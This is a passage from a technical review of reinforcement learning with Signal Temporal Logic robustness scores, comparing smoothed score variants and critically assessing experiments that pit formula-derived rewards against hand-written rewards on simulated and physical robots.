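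Model-free methods, which include most of the reinforcement learning described so far, use the score without differentiating it, so in principle even a yes-or-no reward works. Because exploration adds noise, the average score over many trajectories also usually changes smoothly with the policy's parameters, even though the score of a single trajectory does not.

The difficulty for model-free methods is masking, which Varnai and Dimarogonas call "shadowing". They point out that when several clauses tie for the minimum, the score rises only if all of them improve. Suppose a random change to the policy has an independent one-half chance of improving each of five tied clauses. The score then rises only once in 32 tries on average, and the agent gets no credit for improving four of the five clauses. Masking also happens over time, since the score for "eventually" does not rise when any moment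 but the best one improves.

### The log-sum-exp approximation

The most common smoothing replaces the maximum and minimum of n values with the log-sum-exp function:

smooth max = (1/k) × ln(exp(k·a₁) + … + exp(k·aₙ))

smooth min = −(1/k) × ln(exp(−k·a₁) + … + exp(−k·aₙ))

The parameter k sets the sharpness of the approximation. Aksaray and colleagues used this approximation in their Q-learning method, and in 2017 Pant, Abbas and Mangharam used it to define a "smooth robustness" for controlling robots and other machines.

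The sum inside the smooth maximum is between one and n times its largest term. The smooth maximum therefore exceeds the true maximum by at most ln(n)/k, and the smooth minimum falls below the true minimum by at most the same amount. The error is largest when all the values are equal. Li, Ma and Belta (2017) showed in *A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that the error bounds of the levels in a nested formula add up.

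With a sharpness of 10 and 100 steps, the largest error in the smoothed minimum or maximum is ln(100)/10, or about 0.46. If an agent stays 2.1 m from the obstacle throughout, "always more than 2 m from the obstacle" holds with a margin of 0.1 at every step, but the smoothed score is 0.1 − 0.46 = −0.36, which wrongly indicates a violation. If the agent stays 1.1 m from the goal throughout when it must come within 1 m, the "eventually" clause fails by 0.1 at every step, but its smoothed score is −0.1 + 0.46 = 0.36, which wrongly indicates success.

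The hovering agent even outscores an agent that does the task by spending one step 0.9 m from the goal and the rest of the episode several metres away. The second agent's smoothed score is only 0.1.

An algorithm that maximises the smoothed score would still gain by moving the hovering agent closer to the goal. The danger is greater when something else discourages that movement, such as a penalty on energy use, or when a solver only requires the score to be above zero. *SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) tested the second situation on a simulated wheeled robot. The solver had to minimise effort while keeping the smoothed score above a threshold, and with log-sum-exp it returned a trajectory that violated the formula.

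They also show that "until" produces the worst case by itself. Their example is a robot arm that must stay out of a zone until it picks up a part. If the arm briefly crosses the zone beforehand, every later possible pickup time is scored with the same violation. The smooth maximum adds an amount that grows with the number of these tied scores, so a shallow violation can get a positive score.

A designer can shrink the error by raising the sharpness, k. To stop the hovering agent from scoring above zero, k must exceed ln(100)/0.1, or about 46. But at that sharpness, a step whose margin is 0.1 above the lowest gets only a hundredth of the lowest step's weight, so the gradient is almost as concentrated as it was before smoothing.

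### Scores that keep the sign

Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, keep the log-sum-exp minimum but replace the maximum with a weighted average:

smooth max = Σ aᵢ·exp(k·aᵢ) / Σ exp(k·aᵢ)

An average cannot exceed the largest value, so the hovering agent scores −0.1. The "always" clause still scores −0.36. A positive score therefore proves that the trajectory satisfies the formula, but a negative score does not prove a violation. The average also has a negative gradient with respect to the margin at any step where that margin is more than 1/k below the smoothed maximum, so a small improvement at such a step lowers the score.

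Damera and colleagues also guarantee only that positive scores are correct, but their error does not grow with the number of steps. They choose weights p₁, …, pₙ, none negative and summing to 1, that maximise

Σ pᵢ·aᵢ − (γ/2) × Σ pᵢ²

The first term favours putting weight on the largest values, and the second favours spreading it out. Values far enough below the largest get exactly zero weight. A constant shift then puts the result at or below the true maximum, and a mirrored version does the same for the minimum. The error is at most γ/2, regardless of episode length.

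A different family of scores uses averages of margins to reduce masking. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta proposed the arithmetic-geometric mean in 2019. With margins scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the score for "and" is

- the geometric mean of the values (1 + aᵢ), minus 1, if every margin is positive;
- the sum of the negative margins divided by n, otherwise.

The score's sign correctly shows whether the specification is satisfied or violated, and when all clauses hold, each one contributes to the score. However, the score jumps at zero. Two clauses with margins of 1 and 0.01 score 0.42, but if the second margin falls to −0.01, the score drops to −0.005. Brief violations also receive little weight, because the formula divides them by the total number of steps.

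Later work generalised the averages. For a violated "and", the generalised mean raises the size of each violation to a power q, averages the results over all steps, and takes the q-th root. A larger q brings the score closer to that of the worst step.

The table compares these scores on the two cases above and on a third, in which an "always" clause holds by 0.3 at 99 steps and fails by 1 at the remaining step. The next parts describe the scores in the last two rows.

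| Score | "Always" holds by 0.1 at every step | "Eventually" fails by 0.1 at every step | "Always" fails by 1 at one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Log-sum-exp, k = 10 | −0.36 | 0.36 | −1 |
| Gilpin and colleagues, k = 10 | −0.36 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Damera and colleagues, γ = 0.2 | 0.001 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| Generalised mean, q = 10 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.63 |
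| Varnai and Dimarogonas, ν = 3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.51 |
| Singh and Saha (2023), in *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning*, μ = 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.28 |

### Properties that cannot be had together

Varnai and Dimarogonas listed the properties that a score for "and" should have if an agent is to learn from it. Besides soundness and scale-invariance, they wanted the following:

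- If every clause has the same score, "and" has that score too (idempotence), and the order of the clauses does not matter.
- The score is smooth.
- When clauses tie, improving any one of them raises the score ("shadow-lifting").
- The score lies between the lowest and highest clause.

They then proved that no score can be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere. If the second of two clauses has a positive margin, soundness requires the total score to change sign as the first margin passes through zero. A continuous score must therefore be zero at that point, whatever the second margin's positive value. So the score is flat in the second margin when the first is zero, and by the same argument it is flat in the first when the second is zero. Where both margins are zero, both slopes are zero. If the score were smooth there, raising both margins by a small ε would change it by much less than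 ε, but idempotence requires it to rise by ε.

Smoothing the score with log-sum-exp loses soundness and idempotence. To be smooth, the scores of Gilpin and colleagues and of Damera and colleagues must lack idempotence and the guarantee about negative scores.

Varnai and Dimarogonas instead gave up some smoothness, allowing kinks where clauses tie for the lowest margin. Their score compares each margin with the lowest one, m, through the ratio rᵢ = (aᵢ − m)/m. It is zero when m is zero, and otherwise

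- Σ aᵢ·exp(−ν·rᵢ) / Σ exp(−ν·rᵢ), if m is positive;
- Σ m·exp(rᵢ)·exp(ν·rᵢ) / Σ exp(ν·rᵢ), if m is negative.

This score meets the whole list with the weaker form of smoothness, but it has an odd property that has been proved for any score that does so. If one clause is held at −1 while the other rises from −1, shadow-lifting makes the total rise at first, but the total must return to −1 as the second clause's margin grows without limit. With ν = 3, the total peaks at about −0.92 when the second clause is at −0.6, and falls to −0.97 when that clause reaches zero. An agent that cannot fix the first clause can therefore score higher by leaving the second one violated than by satisfying it.

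### Tests of the scores as training rewards

Varnai and Dimarogonas compared three scores on a simulated robot that had to visit each of two nearby regions at least once every four seconds during a ten-second episode. Their learning algorithm samples variations of a controller and moves towards the better ones, so it needs no gradient of the score. They ran it 25 times for each setting, varying how strongly a built-in controller guided the robot towards the right timing.

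Without guidance, the ordinary minimum led to a feasible solution in 84% of runs, the paper's own score in 60%, and the arithmetic-geometric mean in 48%. With weak guidance, the minimum and the paper's score succeeded in every run, and the arithmetic-geometric mean succeeded in 28%. When the paper's score worked, it reached satisfaction 20–25% sooner than the minimum. So reducing masking made learning faster on this task but, without guidance, less reliable. The paper attributes the arithmetic-geometric mean's poor results partly to its jumps.

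Singh and Saha ran a broader comparison on six standard simulated robots. Their own score for "and" starts from the average margin and subtracts a penalty for the gap δ between the highest and lowest margins:

(Σ aᵢ − δ·erf(μ·δ)) / n

The error function, erf, rises smoothly from 0 towards 1, and δ is also smoothed. The score is not sound, since it is 0.28 in the table's third case even though the clause fails badly at one step. Because the formula divides the penalty by n, the score over a long window is close to a plain average, so good steps can offset bad ones, as in a hand-shaped reward.

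They argue that a reward does not need soundness, because an agent can learn good behaviour even from a formula it can never satisfy. This is partly right, since adding a constant to every trajectory's score could make all the signs wrong without changing which policy is best. But averaging changes which trajectories rank higher.

For the one-legged hopper, the formula requires the speed to exceed 0.5 at some point in the next 15 steps, and the height and body angle to stay within limits throughout the next 20. At every step, the agent receives the score over the most recent window, and a standard model-free algorithm maximises the sum of these scores. The table gives the distance each trained robot covered and its average margin, calculated with the ordinary minimum and maximum regardless of the score used in training.

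| Robot | Distance, trained on minimum and maximum | Distance, trained on Singh and Saha's score | Margin, trained on minimum and maximum | Margin, trained on Singh and Saha's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 308 | 542 | 7.30 | 12.04 |
| Hopper | 12.1 | 17.3 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Ant | 35.0 | 85.0 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Walker | 8.6 | 18.7 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Swimmer | −1.6 | 7.2 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
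| Humanoid | 6.7 | 26.8 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Every robot travelled farther when trained with the averaged score. When measured by the formula's margin, however, the ordinary score tied or led in four of the six tasks. Masking explains the difference. The height and angle margins cannot grow beyond a fixed range, so once the speed margin exceeds them, going faster always raises an average but does not raise the minimum. The benchmarks' designers want robots to go as fast as possible, but the formulas only set a speed threshold. The longer distances therefore show that the averaged score suits the benchmark, not that it makes an agent better at satisfying the formula.

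HalfCheetah is the clearest case in favour of averaging, because its formula has no safety clause and the averaged score also did best on the formula's own margin. The ordinary score counts only the fastest moment in each ten-step window, while the averaged score gives some credit for every step. But the reported spread covers 100 test episodes of each trained controller, so it does not show how much the results vary between training runs. The extended version, *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications* (2025), includes another HalfCheetah controller trained on the averaged score for a million steps. It covered 416, compared with 542 in the main comparison, which puts it close to the arithmetic-geometric mean (406) and below Varnai and Dimarogonas's score (471).

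The log-sum-exp results are weak evidence about how well that method works. The hopper barely moved and failed its safety clause in all 100 tests, but Singh and Saha used a sharpness of 1. At that sharpness, the error over a window of about 20 steps can reach 3, several times the margins that the formula is meant to distinguish. They also tuned their own score by testing several values on these robots, while the rival scores kept fixed settings.

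Their list of properties also wrongly marks log-sum-exp as failing the shadow-lifting test. When n margins tie, the smooth minimum has a slope of 1/n with respect to each margin, which passes the test. Masking returns only as the margins move apart or the sharpness increases.

Thresholds in the formula still needed tuning. In a variant of the hopper task, the robot covered a distance of 15.9 with a threshold of 0.1 and 20.7 with a threshold of 0.5. When Singh and Saha raised the threshold to 1, the robot did not move forward and failed every safety test.

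### Gradients through the score

Li and colleagues' policy search combines the two approaches. It differentiates the smoothed score but needs no model of the robot. In each round, the algorithm collects 40 trajectories and adjusts each one in the direction that raises the smoothed score. It keeps the adjustments small because it has no other way to ensure that the robot could follow the new path. It then fits a probability distribution to the adjusted trajectories and shifts the policy towards the original trajectories that are most likely under that distribution.

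When a simulated vehicle had to reach a goal and avoid an obstacle, the smoothed method did about as well as a model-free method that used the unsmoothed score as a reward at the end of each episode. When the vehicle had to visit three goals in order without returning to any of them, the smoothed method learned faster and ended with a better policy. The algorithms differed as well as the scores, so the smoothing may not explain the whole difference. The smoothed formula that the paper prints for the easier task is also missing its maximum, so it requires the vehicle to be at the goal at every step rather than at some step.

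Li and colleagues also state, with a sketched proof, that smoothing leaves the best trajectory unchanged when the sharpness k is high enough. This cannot hold in general. If two clauses score x and 2 − 3x, their minimum is highest at x = 0.5, but their smooth minimum is highest at x = 0.5 − ln(3)/(4k), which is below 0.5 for every finite k. The shift is only about 0.03 at k = 10. In Li and colleagues' experiments, higher sharpness gave faster learning and better final scores, with diminishing returns.

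Software now automates the differentiation. STLCG turns a formula into a graph of simple operations, so standard machine-learning tools can pass gradients back through it. Its successor, *STLCG++* (2025), lays out copies of the trajectory in a grid and hides, or "masks", the entries outside each time window, which lets a computer evaluate all the windows in parallel. *GradSTL* (2025) computes the derivative of a smoothed score with respect to any state variable. Meng and Fan trained policies directly on a differentiable score in 2023, and *TGPO* (2025) uses their method as a baseline.

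The optimisation remains difficult even with these tools. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) notes that the ordinary score is non-convex as well as non-smooth, so it can have many separate peaks. Smoothing removes the kinks but usually leaves several peaks. If an agent can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, following the gradient improves whichever route it started with. Gilpin and colleagues describe an exact alternative for linear systems, which finds the best trajectory by introducing a whole-number variable for every predicate at every step. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of those variables.

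Long episodes also reduce the share of the gradient that the log-sum-exp minimum puts on a violation. Suppose a single step violates an "always" clause, its margin is 0.05 below that of all the other steps, and the designer sets the sharpness so that the approximation error never exceeds 0.1. The log-sum-exp minimum puts 9% of its gradient on the violation when there are 100 other steps, and 3% when there are 1,000. The score of Damera and colleagues puts about 25% there in both cases. In their simulation of a robot arm working beside a person, lengthening the task from 10 to 80 seconds cut the log-sum-exp weight on the violating steps from 0.22 to 0.04, while the weight under their score stayed at 1. They tested this by optimising individual trajectories, not by training policies, and claim the benefit only for solvers that follow the gradient directly.

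The other problem is in the simulator, so smoothing the score cannot remove it. To find how an early action affects a late state, the program multiplies the effects of all the steps in between. A small change that grows by 10% at each step becomes almost 14,000 times larger after 100 steps, and one that shrinks by 10% at each step almost disappears. According to *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025), gradients computed this way become unreliable beyond roughly 100 steps. The agent also still needs memory, even if it receives intermediate scores. The paper's method drops STL's time windows and uses a compact finite-state memory of progress through the task.

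## Experiments comparing the score with hand-written rewards

Whether agents learn faster from the score than from hand-written rewards depends on how much work went into those rewards and how the experimenters measured success. The score mostly did better in the early tests. Hand-written rewards mostly did better in the broadest test, from 2025, although its formulas use a different scoring scale from STL's.

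### A simulated arm and a real toaster

Li and colleagues gave a simulated three-joint arm two tasks. In the first, the tip of the arm had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. In the second, it had to visit three goals in a fixed order, without returning to any of them, while avoiding three obstacles.

Li and colleagues compared the robustness score with two hand-written rewards. One gave fixed values for events, such as 5 for being at the goal and −2 for being inside an obstacle. The other was the weighted distance reward described earlier, which in the second task also rewarded the arm for keeping away from the two goals that were not the current target. They searched a grid of weights for the distance reward and reported the best outcome. They trained with four random seeds per reward.

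On the first task, the tuned distance reward did about as well as the score. On the second, the score did much better than the hand-written rewards, and the arm learned nothing useful from the event reward because the events were too rare. The hand-written rewards did only slightly better with a version of the algorithm that learns from the reward at each step. The score could not be used with that version because it was available only at the end of the episode.

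Li and colleagues measured success in both tasks by the average robustness score, which only one group of agents had been trained to maximize. They chose it because a positive score always means the agent satisfied the specification, whereas the meaning of the hand-written rewards depends on their weights. Counting the trajectories with a positive score would have used the same guarantee without letting a high average hide frequent failures.

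The distance reward was also a weak baseline in one respect, because it rewards extra clearance even when the arm is nowhere near an obstacle. With two obstacles, the goal's weight must be more than double the obstacles' weight to guarantee that resting at the goal gives the highest reward. A designer could avoid this by penalising the arm only when it is within a few centimetres of an obstacle. Li and colleagues make a similar point, noting that a penalty for hitting the toaster matters only on contact, but they did not try a reward of that kind.

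In the toaster experiment, the Baxter robot had to carry the bread to the slot and release it at the right moment. Training took 80 updates, each using 10 attempts of about six seconds. The hand-written reward combined three weighted terms for closeness to the slot, distance from the toaster, and gripper position. The gripper was supposed to stay closed until the hand came within 3 cm of the slot, then open. Li and colleagues tuned the weights by hand because an exhaustive search on a physical robot was infeasible.

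They then ran each trained policy 10 times. The policy trained on the score succeeded every time, while the one trained on the hand-written reward never learned when to open the gripper. This is better evidence than the arm plots, because anyone can see whether the toast is in the slot. However, it covers only one task, and the hand-written reward may have failed because of its weights. Its gripper term ran up to 100 while its distances were in metres, so a useful set of weights had to span several orders of magnitude. The formula avoided this problem only because of the hand normalisation described earlier.

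### Paying the score during the episode

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh objected in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications* (2019) that a single score for the whole episode rewards or punishes every action in it equally. They instead scored a short stretch of trajectory starting at each step and used that score as the step's reward.

The first test was cart-pole, a standard benchmark in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The usual reward gives 1 for every step on which the pole is within 12° of vertical and the cart is within 2 units of the centre, and subtracts 10 otherwise. An agent can exploit this by drifting slowly along the track, since the episode ends before the cart runs out of room. The temporal-logic formula instead required the pole to stay within 2° of vertical, the cart to stay within 0.5 units of the centre, and the cart's speed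 to keep returning to almost zero.

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh measured how long each agent balanced the pole, up to 500 steps. Early in training, the agents trained on the formula began to balance it for longer than those trained on the usual reward. The usual reward is based almost exactly on balancing time, so this measure did not favour the formula. But the formula gave the agents more information, because its score changed as the pole began to lean, while the usual reward stayed at 1 until the pole had nearly fallen. A hand-written penalty on the angle would give the same early information about leaning, but the experiment did not include one. The scoring rules were also unusual, using sums and products instead of maximums and minimums.

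The second test used a simulated quadrotor, a four-propeller drone, which had to fly to a random point. The hand-written reward came from earlier work on drones and had four carefully chosen weights, for distance, orientation, rotation and speed. The formula required the drone to get within 5 cm of the point in 5 seconds and never rotate faster than 5° per second. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh conclude that the formula "performs much better than a hand-engineered reward function". Their plot can't support this, because it shows each group of agents earning its own reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a curve that rises faster on one reward doesn't show that the drone flew better.

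The quadrotor's reward did not check the deadline in the formula either. Each simulation step lasted 5 milliseconds and each scored stretch covered 100 steps, or half a second, which was too short to show whether the drone reached the target within 5 seconds. In effect, the reward depended on how close the drone would come to the target in the next half-second and how fast it was rotating, which made it similar to an ordinary distance reward. *Structured Rewarding using STL*, a poster on the same method, warns that the method does not guarantee a good policy for systems as complex as a quadrotor.

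*Training Agents to Satisfy Timed and Untimed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hamilton, Robinette and Johnson, 2022) introduced STLGym, a tool that replaces a benchmark's reward with a formula's score. The fullest account of the experiments is in Hamilton's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022). One experiment trained 30 agents to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. Ten used the benchmark's own reward, which penalizes the square of the angle and, less heavily, speed and effort. Another ten received the score for the formula "eventually always, the angle is within 0.5 radians of upright" once, at the end of the episode. The last ten received that formula's score for the trajectory so far at every step.

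The agents rewarded at every step learned fastest, even when Hamilton measured them by the benchmark's own reward. Those rewarded only at the end of an episode failed to learn a good policy. Li and colleagues' robots did learn from a score given at the end, but with an algorithm that compares whole trajectories, while the one Hamilton used has to estimate how much each of 200 steps contributed to the score.

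The winning reward is 0.5 minus the size of the current angle, which a designer could have written by hand in one line. To score "eventually always" on the trajectory so far, the program takes the lowest margin in each stretch that ends at the present step and keeps the highest of these values. Every stretch includes the present step, so none can score higher than the present margin, and the stretch containing only that step scores exactly that margin. The experiment shows that this reward works better than the benchmark's squared angle with its extra penalties, but it provides little evidence about temporal logic.

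In another experiment, Hamilton took cart-pole agents that had learned to balance for the benchmark's 200 steps and ran them for longer. Some dropped the pole soon after step 200. After retraining on formulas that required the cart to settle near the centre and the pole to settle within 5° of vertical, the example agents balanced the pole until step 500. This shows that a formula can repair a trained agent, but the additional training may also have helped. The experiment had no control group that continued training on the usual reward, with either the usual episode length or longer episodes.

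Hamilton also compared joining the pole and cart requirements with "and" to adding their scores, with or without weights that made the two equally valuable. The "and" version learned fastest and had the highest final score, even when measured by the weighted sum. The units help explain this. The "and" score is the smaller of the two margins, and the pole's margin can never exceed 0.21 radians while the cart's can reach 2.4 units, so the cart affects the score only when it is almost at the edge of the track. The agent could therefore concentrate on the pole, which is the harder part.

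### Planning, and ranking the requirements

In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020) used random actions to train a neural network that predicts how a simulated system moves. At every step, their program searched for the sequence of actions whose predicted trajectory had the highest score, then carried out the first action. They used the benchmark's reward only to evaluate the result, and did not train a second agent on that reward for comparison.

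The planner earned the maximum of 200 on cart-pole. On Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, it averaged 89.06 over 30 runs. This is just below the 90 at which the benchmark counts as solved, although Kapoor and colleagues write that the planner reached that threshold. A failed run earns at most 0 and a successful one at most 100, so the car must have reached the top in at least 89% of runs. A simulated robot arm reached its target every time. These results show that a planner can use the score to solve simple tasks, but a planner using the original rewards might have done equally well.

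A separate line of work ranks requirements by importance. *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021), originally titled *From STL Rulebooks to Rewards*, sorts them into safety, target and comfort. For example, a self-driving car must first avoid collisions, then make progress, then drive smoothly. In the journal version, *HPRS* (2025), the reward is a sum of three terms, and the target term depends on the safety term.

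The method builds on potential-based shaping, a standard way to guide an agent without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns every state s a potential Φ(s), and each move from s to s′ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where γ is the rate at which the agent discounts later rewards. Each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so almost all of these terms cancel in the total and the agent cannot gain extra reward by going in circles. Because shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, it does not correct mistakes in the underlying reward.

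Berducci and colleagues report that their method learned faster than other leading methods, produced more comfortable behaviour, and transferred successfully from simulation to small physical race cars in two driving scenarios. Their reward ranks the requirements and adds up the terms, whereas the robustness score takes a minimum, which treats a collision margin and a comfort margin alike. The results are therefore evidence for ranking requirements inside a reward, not for the robustness score.

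### Twelve environments with a hidden measure

Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, ran the broadest comparison, on 12 simulated environments. In each environment, they compared a hand-written reward (usually the one supplied with the benchmark) with a reward from formulas that are simply true or false and a reward from graded formulas. They measured "task completion", a number from 0 to 100% that a program computed at the end of each episode and that was never given to the agent.

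Their graded logic resembles STL. It keeps the minimums and maximums, but every value lies between 0 and 1, "not" subtracts the value from 1, and the operators have no time windows. No fixed value separates satisfaction from violation. In cart-pole, for example, a value of 0.3 for "balanced" means the pole leans 70% of the way to its limit, which is acceptable, but a value of 0.3 for "reach goal" means the cart has covered only 30% of the distance. All poles beyond the limit get a 0, however far they have fallen, whereas STL would give them different scores.

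The agent's reward at each step is a weighted sum of several formulas' values so far. Once the agent violates a safety formula, it gets no further positive reward. Adalat and Belardinelli chose the weights by hand. In Acrobot, where a two-link pendulum must swing its tip up to a target height, the graded version gives height a weight of 50 and upward speed a weight of 10, and subtracts 1 per step. The experiments therefore compare two kinds of weighted reward, one of which uses logic in its terms.

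The table gives average task completion in percent. In four small grid worlds, the "graded" version used only true/false predicates, so the last column shows whether it had any graded ones.

| Environment | Hand-written | True/false formulas | Graded formulas | Graded predicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 | yes |
| Cart-pole | 44.7 | 30.9 | 33.3 | yes |
| Mountain Car | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 | yes |
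| Pendulum | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 | yes |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.8 | 7.4 | 14.4 | yes |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5 | 43.4 | 45.6 | yes |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0 | 27.1 | 28.7 | yes |
| Sokoban | 50.2 | 52.0 | 53.2 | yes |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 | no |
| Cliff Walking | 85.3 | 84.4 | 85.0 | no |
| Taxi | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 | no |
| Island Navigation | 96.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 | no |

The hand-written reward beat the graded formulas in nine environments. It lost clearly on Mountain Car and Sokoban, and the difference on Frozen Lake is within the margin of error. Of the eight environments with graded predicates, the hand-written reward won six and lost two. Its large leads on Taxi and Island Navigation are evidence against the formulas used there, but they are not evidence for or against grading.

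The Mountain Car result is weaker evidence for the formulas than it appears. Task completion rises with the car's position, from 0% at the left edge of the track to 100% at the goal. The bottom of the valley is about 40% of the way along, so a car that never climbs scores about 40%. All three rewards gave results within a few points of that. Kapoor and colleagues' planner solved a version of the same task with a plain "eventually, reach the top" formula, which suggests that the learning algorithm was more of an obstacle here than the reward.

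In Sokoban, the agent has to push a box out of its way without leaving it somewhere it can never be moved from. The benchmark's designers left this side effect out of the reward to see whether agents would avoid it unprompted. The temporal-logic formulas penalize it, with a full penalty for a box in a corner and half for a box against one wall. The gain was only three points, even though an explicit rule should help most in a case like this.

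Graded formulas beat true/false ones in 11 of the 12 environments, but some of these wins come from differences other than grading. For the pendulum, the true/false version counts the position as upright only when the cosine of the angle is exactly 1, which almost never happens in a continuous simulation. In Taxi, the true/false version attaches a penalty to "always, dropping off with no passenger aboard", which becomes permanently false once the taxi does anything else. The graded version puts "eventually" in front of this formula, which makes the penalty apply to the current step, by the same reasoning as for Hamilton's pendulum. The six-point gap on Taxi may therefore come from a better formula rather than from grading.

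The result for Acrobot is harder to explain. Its usual reward subtracts 1 per step until the tip reaches the target height. The true/false formulas subtract the same amount and add 10 when the tip gets there, so they should be at least as easy to learn from, yet they led to 4.8% completion, compared with 99.1% for the usual reward. Infrequent feedback can't be the whole cause, because the usual reward is just as uninformative.

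Adalat and Belardinelli give two reasons why the formulas did worse than the hand-written rewards where they did. The formulas could use only what the agent could observe, while some hand-written rewards used other information from the simulator. In small grids with obstacles, they also found that a graded distance to the goal could lead the agent into dead ends, so they used true/false predicates there instead. Both reasons suggest that better predicates would improve the results, but finding predicates that guide the agent well is much the same work as shaping a reward by hand.

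### Tuning and the measure of success

In these experiments, the effort spent tuning the hand-written reward ranged from a grid search on the simulated arm to none on Hamilton's pendulum, which used the benchmark's standard reward. None of the head-to-head tests described in detail here used a reward written by a language model, although language models now do much of the reward shaping. A model can propose a set of weights and revise them repeatedly based on the training results. That would remove much of the labour that formulas are supposed to save, and it might have fixed the reward that failed on the toaster. Language models can also draft and revise formulas, so a fair test today would allow the same number of revisions and the same training budget for hand-written rewards and formulas.

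Different measures of success can rank even simple trajectories differently. In the goal-and-obstacle task, the agent that passed too close to the obstacle scored −0.5, although it ended 0.4 m from the goal. A second agent that kept its distance from the obstacle but stopped 1.2 m from the goal would score −0.2. The second agent would rank higher by robustness score, but the first would rank higher by final distance to the goal. They would tie at zero on satisfaction probability because both violate the formula.

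Li and colleagues evaluated agents on their simulated arm by the robustness score, which favored those trained to keep their worst margin high. Adalat and Belardinelli mostly measured progress at the end of the episode, which favors a reward for progress. The choice of measure matters even when the measure and the formulas share the same predicates. For Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot, both use how upright the robot is and how close its speed is to a target. The formulas use the operator "always", so one early stumble lowers the reward for the rest of the episode, but it doesn't affect the measure, which averages the two values at the final step. The hand-written reward scored higher, 16.8% to 14.4%.

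Adalat and Belardinelli averaged task completion over all training episodes, including those before the agents had learned anything. An agent that fails completely for the first quarter of training and then performs perfectly averages 75%, and so does one that stays at 75% throughout. The 20-point gap on Island Navigation could therefore mean slower learning, a worse final policy, or both. A designer who wants to deploy the finished agent cares mainly about the final policy.

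*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* tests its agents every 100,000 steps with learning switched off, running 100 episodes and evaluating each formula separately. Running the same tests on agents trained with hand-written rewards as well would show which requirements each kind of agent breaks, and how often.

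## Experiments comparing the score with other rewards built from the same formula

A designer who has written a formula can use a program to derive rewards other than its robustness score. In recent tests, agents trained on these rewards mostly did better than agents trained on the score. Many of the alternatives were first developed to cope with history dependence, meaning that the score depends on the whole trajectory.

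### One position, two right answers

In the task "visit A, then B", a robot halfway between the two regions should head for B if it has already been to A, and for A if it has not. A policy based only on the robot's position gets one of these cases wrong. Aksaray and colleagues point out that the time left matters too. An agent just outside a region it must enter before a deadline has to go in immediately if only one step remains, but early in the episode it can go elsewhere first.

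The reward also comes late, because the score exists only for a complete trajectory. One remedy is to score the trajectory so far at every step and add up the scores. This worked on Hamilton's pendulum, but it can change which behaviour gets the highest reward.

For example, suppose the task is "eventually within 1 m of the goal", over five steps. The running score is the highest margin so far, where the margin is 1 m minus the agent's distance from the goal. One agent walks straight at the goal and stops behind a glass wall, 1.2 m from the goal. Another walks around the wall and reaches the goal on the last step.

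| Running score at step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops behind the glass | −7 | −3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −10.6 | −0.2 |
| Walks around the wall | −7 | −7 | −7 | −3 | 0.5 | −23.5 | 0.5 |

The agent behind the glass fails the task but gets the higher sum because it came close to the goal early. If the episode lasted another 19 steps and both agents stood still, the agent at the goal would have the higher sum, although neither agent's final score would have changed.

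Rewarding the agent only for the change in the running score at each step removes this distortion. The changes add up to the final score, as long as the algorithm does not discount later rewards. But the reward for a step then depends on the best margin so far, so the agent has to remember that margin.

### Storing recent states

Aksaray and colleagues gave their agent a memory by replacing its state with a list of its last few states. They limited the formulas to an outer "always" or "eventually" around an inner formula with a short window, such as "always, within the next two steps, visit A and visit B". The list only has to be long enough to score the inner formula, which takes three states in this example. After each step the agent receives exp(β × inner score) if the outer operator is "eventually", or −exp(−β × inner score) if it is "always", with β set to 50.

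The sum of these rewards ranks individual trajectories in the same order as the log-sum-exp approximation of the full score. Aksaray and colleagues assume that this also holds for averages over many trajectories, and they use the assumption to bound the loss from the approximation. The assumption fails in a random environment because a few extreme outcomes dominate an average of exponentials.

Suppose one agent breaks an "always" rule by 0.1 in every episode. If only the worst moment of each episode counts, its average loss is exp(5), or about 148. Another agent keeps the rule with a margin of 0.3 in 99% of episodes and breaks it by 0.3 in the other 1%. Its average loss is 1% of exp(15), or about 33,000, so the agent that always fails gets the higher reward. With "eventually", the distortion encourages risk-taking, because a 10% chance of scoring 0.5 has a higher average reward than a certain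 score of 0.4.

This did no visible harm in the experiments, which compared two rewards built from the same formula. A simulated robot on a 16-cell grid had to visit two regions in every two-step window, and about 7% of its moves did not go as intended. After 2,000 training episodes, the agent trained on the inner formula's score satisfied the full formula on 93.6% of its trajectories, compared with 73.2% for the agent rewarded only for whether the inner formula held. On an easier task, reaching a single region within seven steps, both agents succeeded almost every time, but the one trained on the score went deeper into the region.

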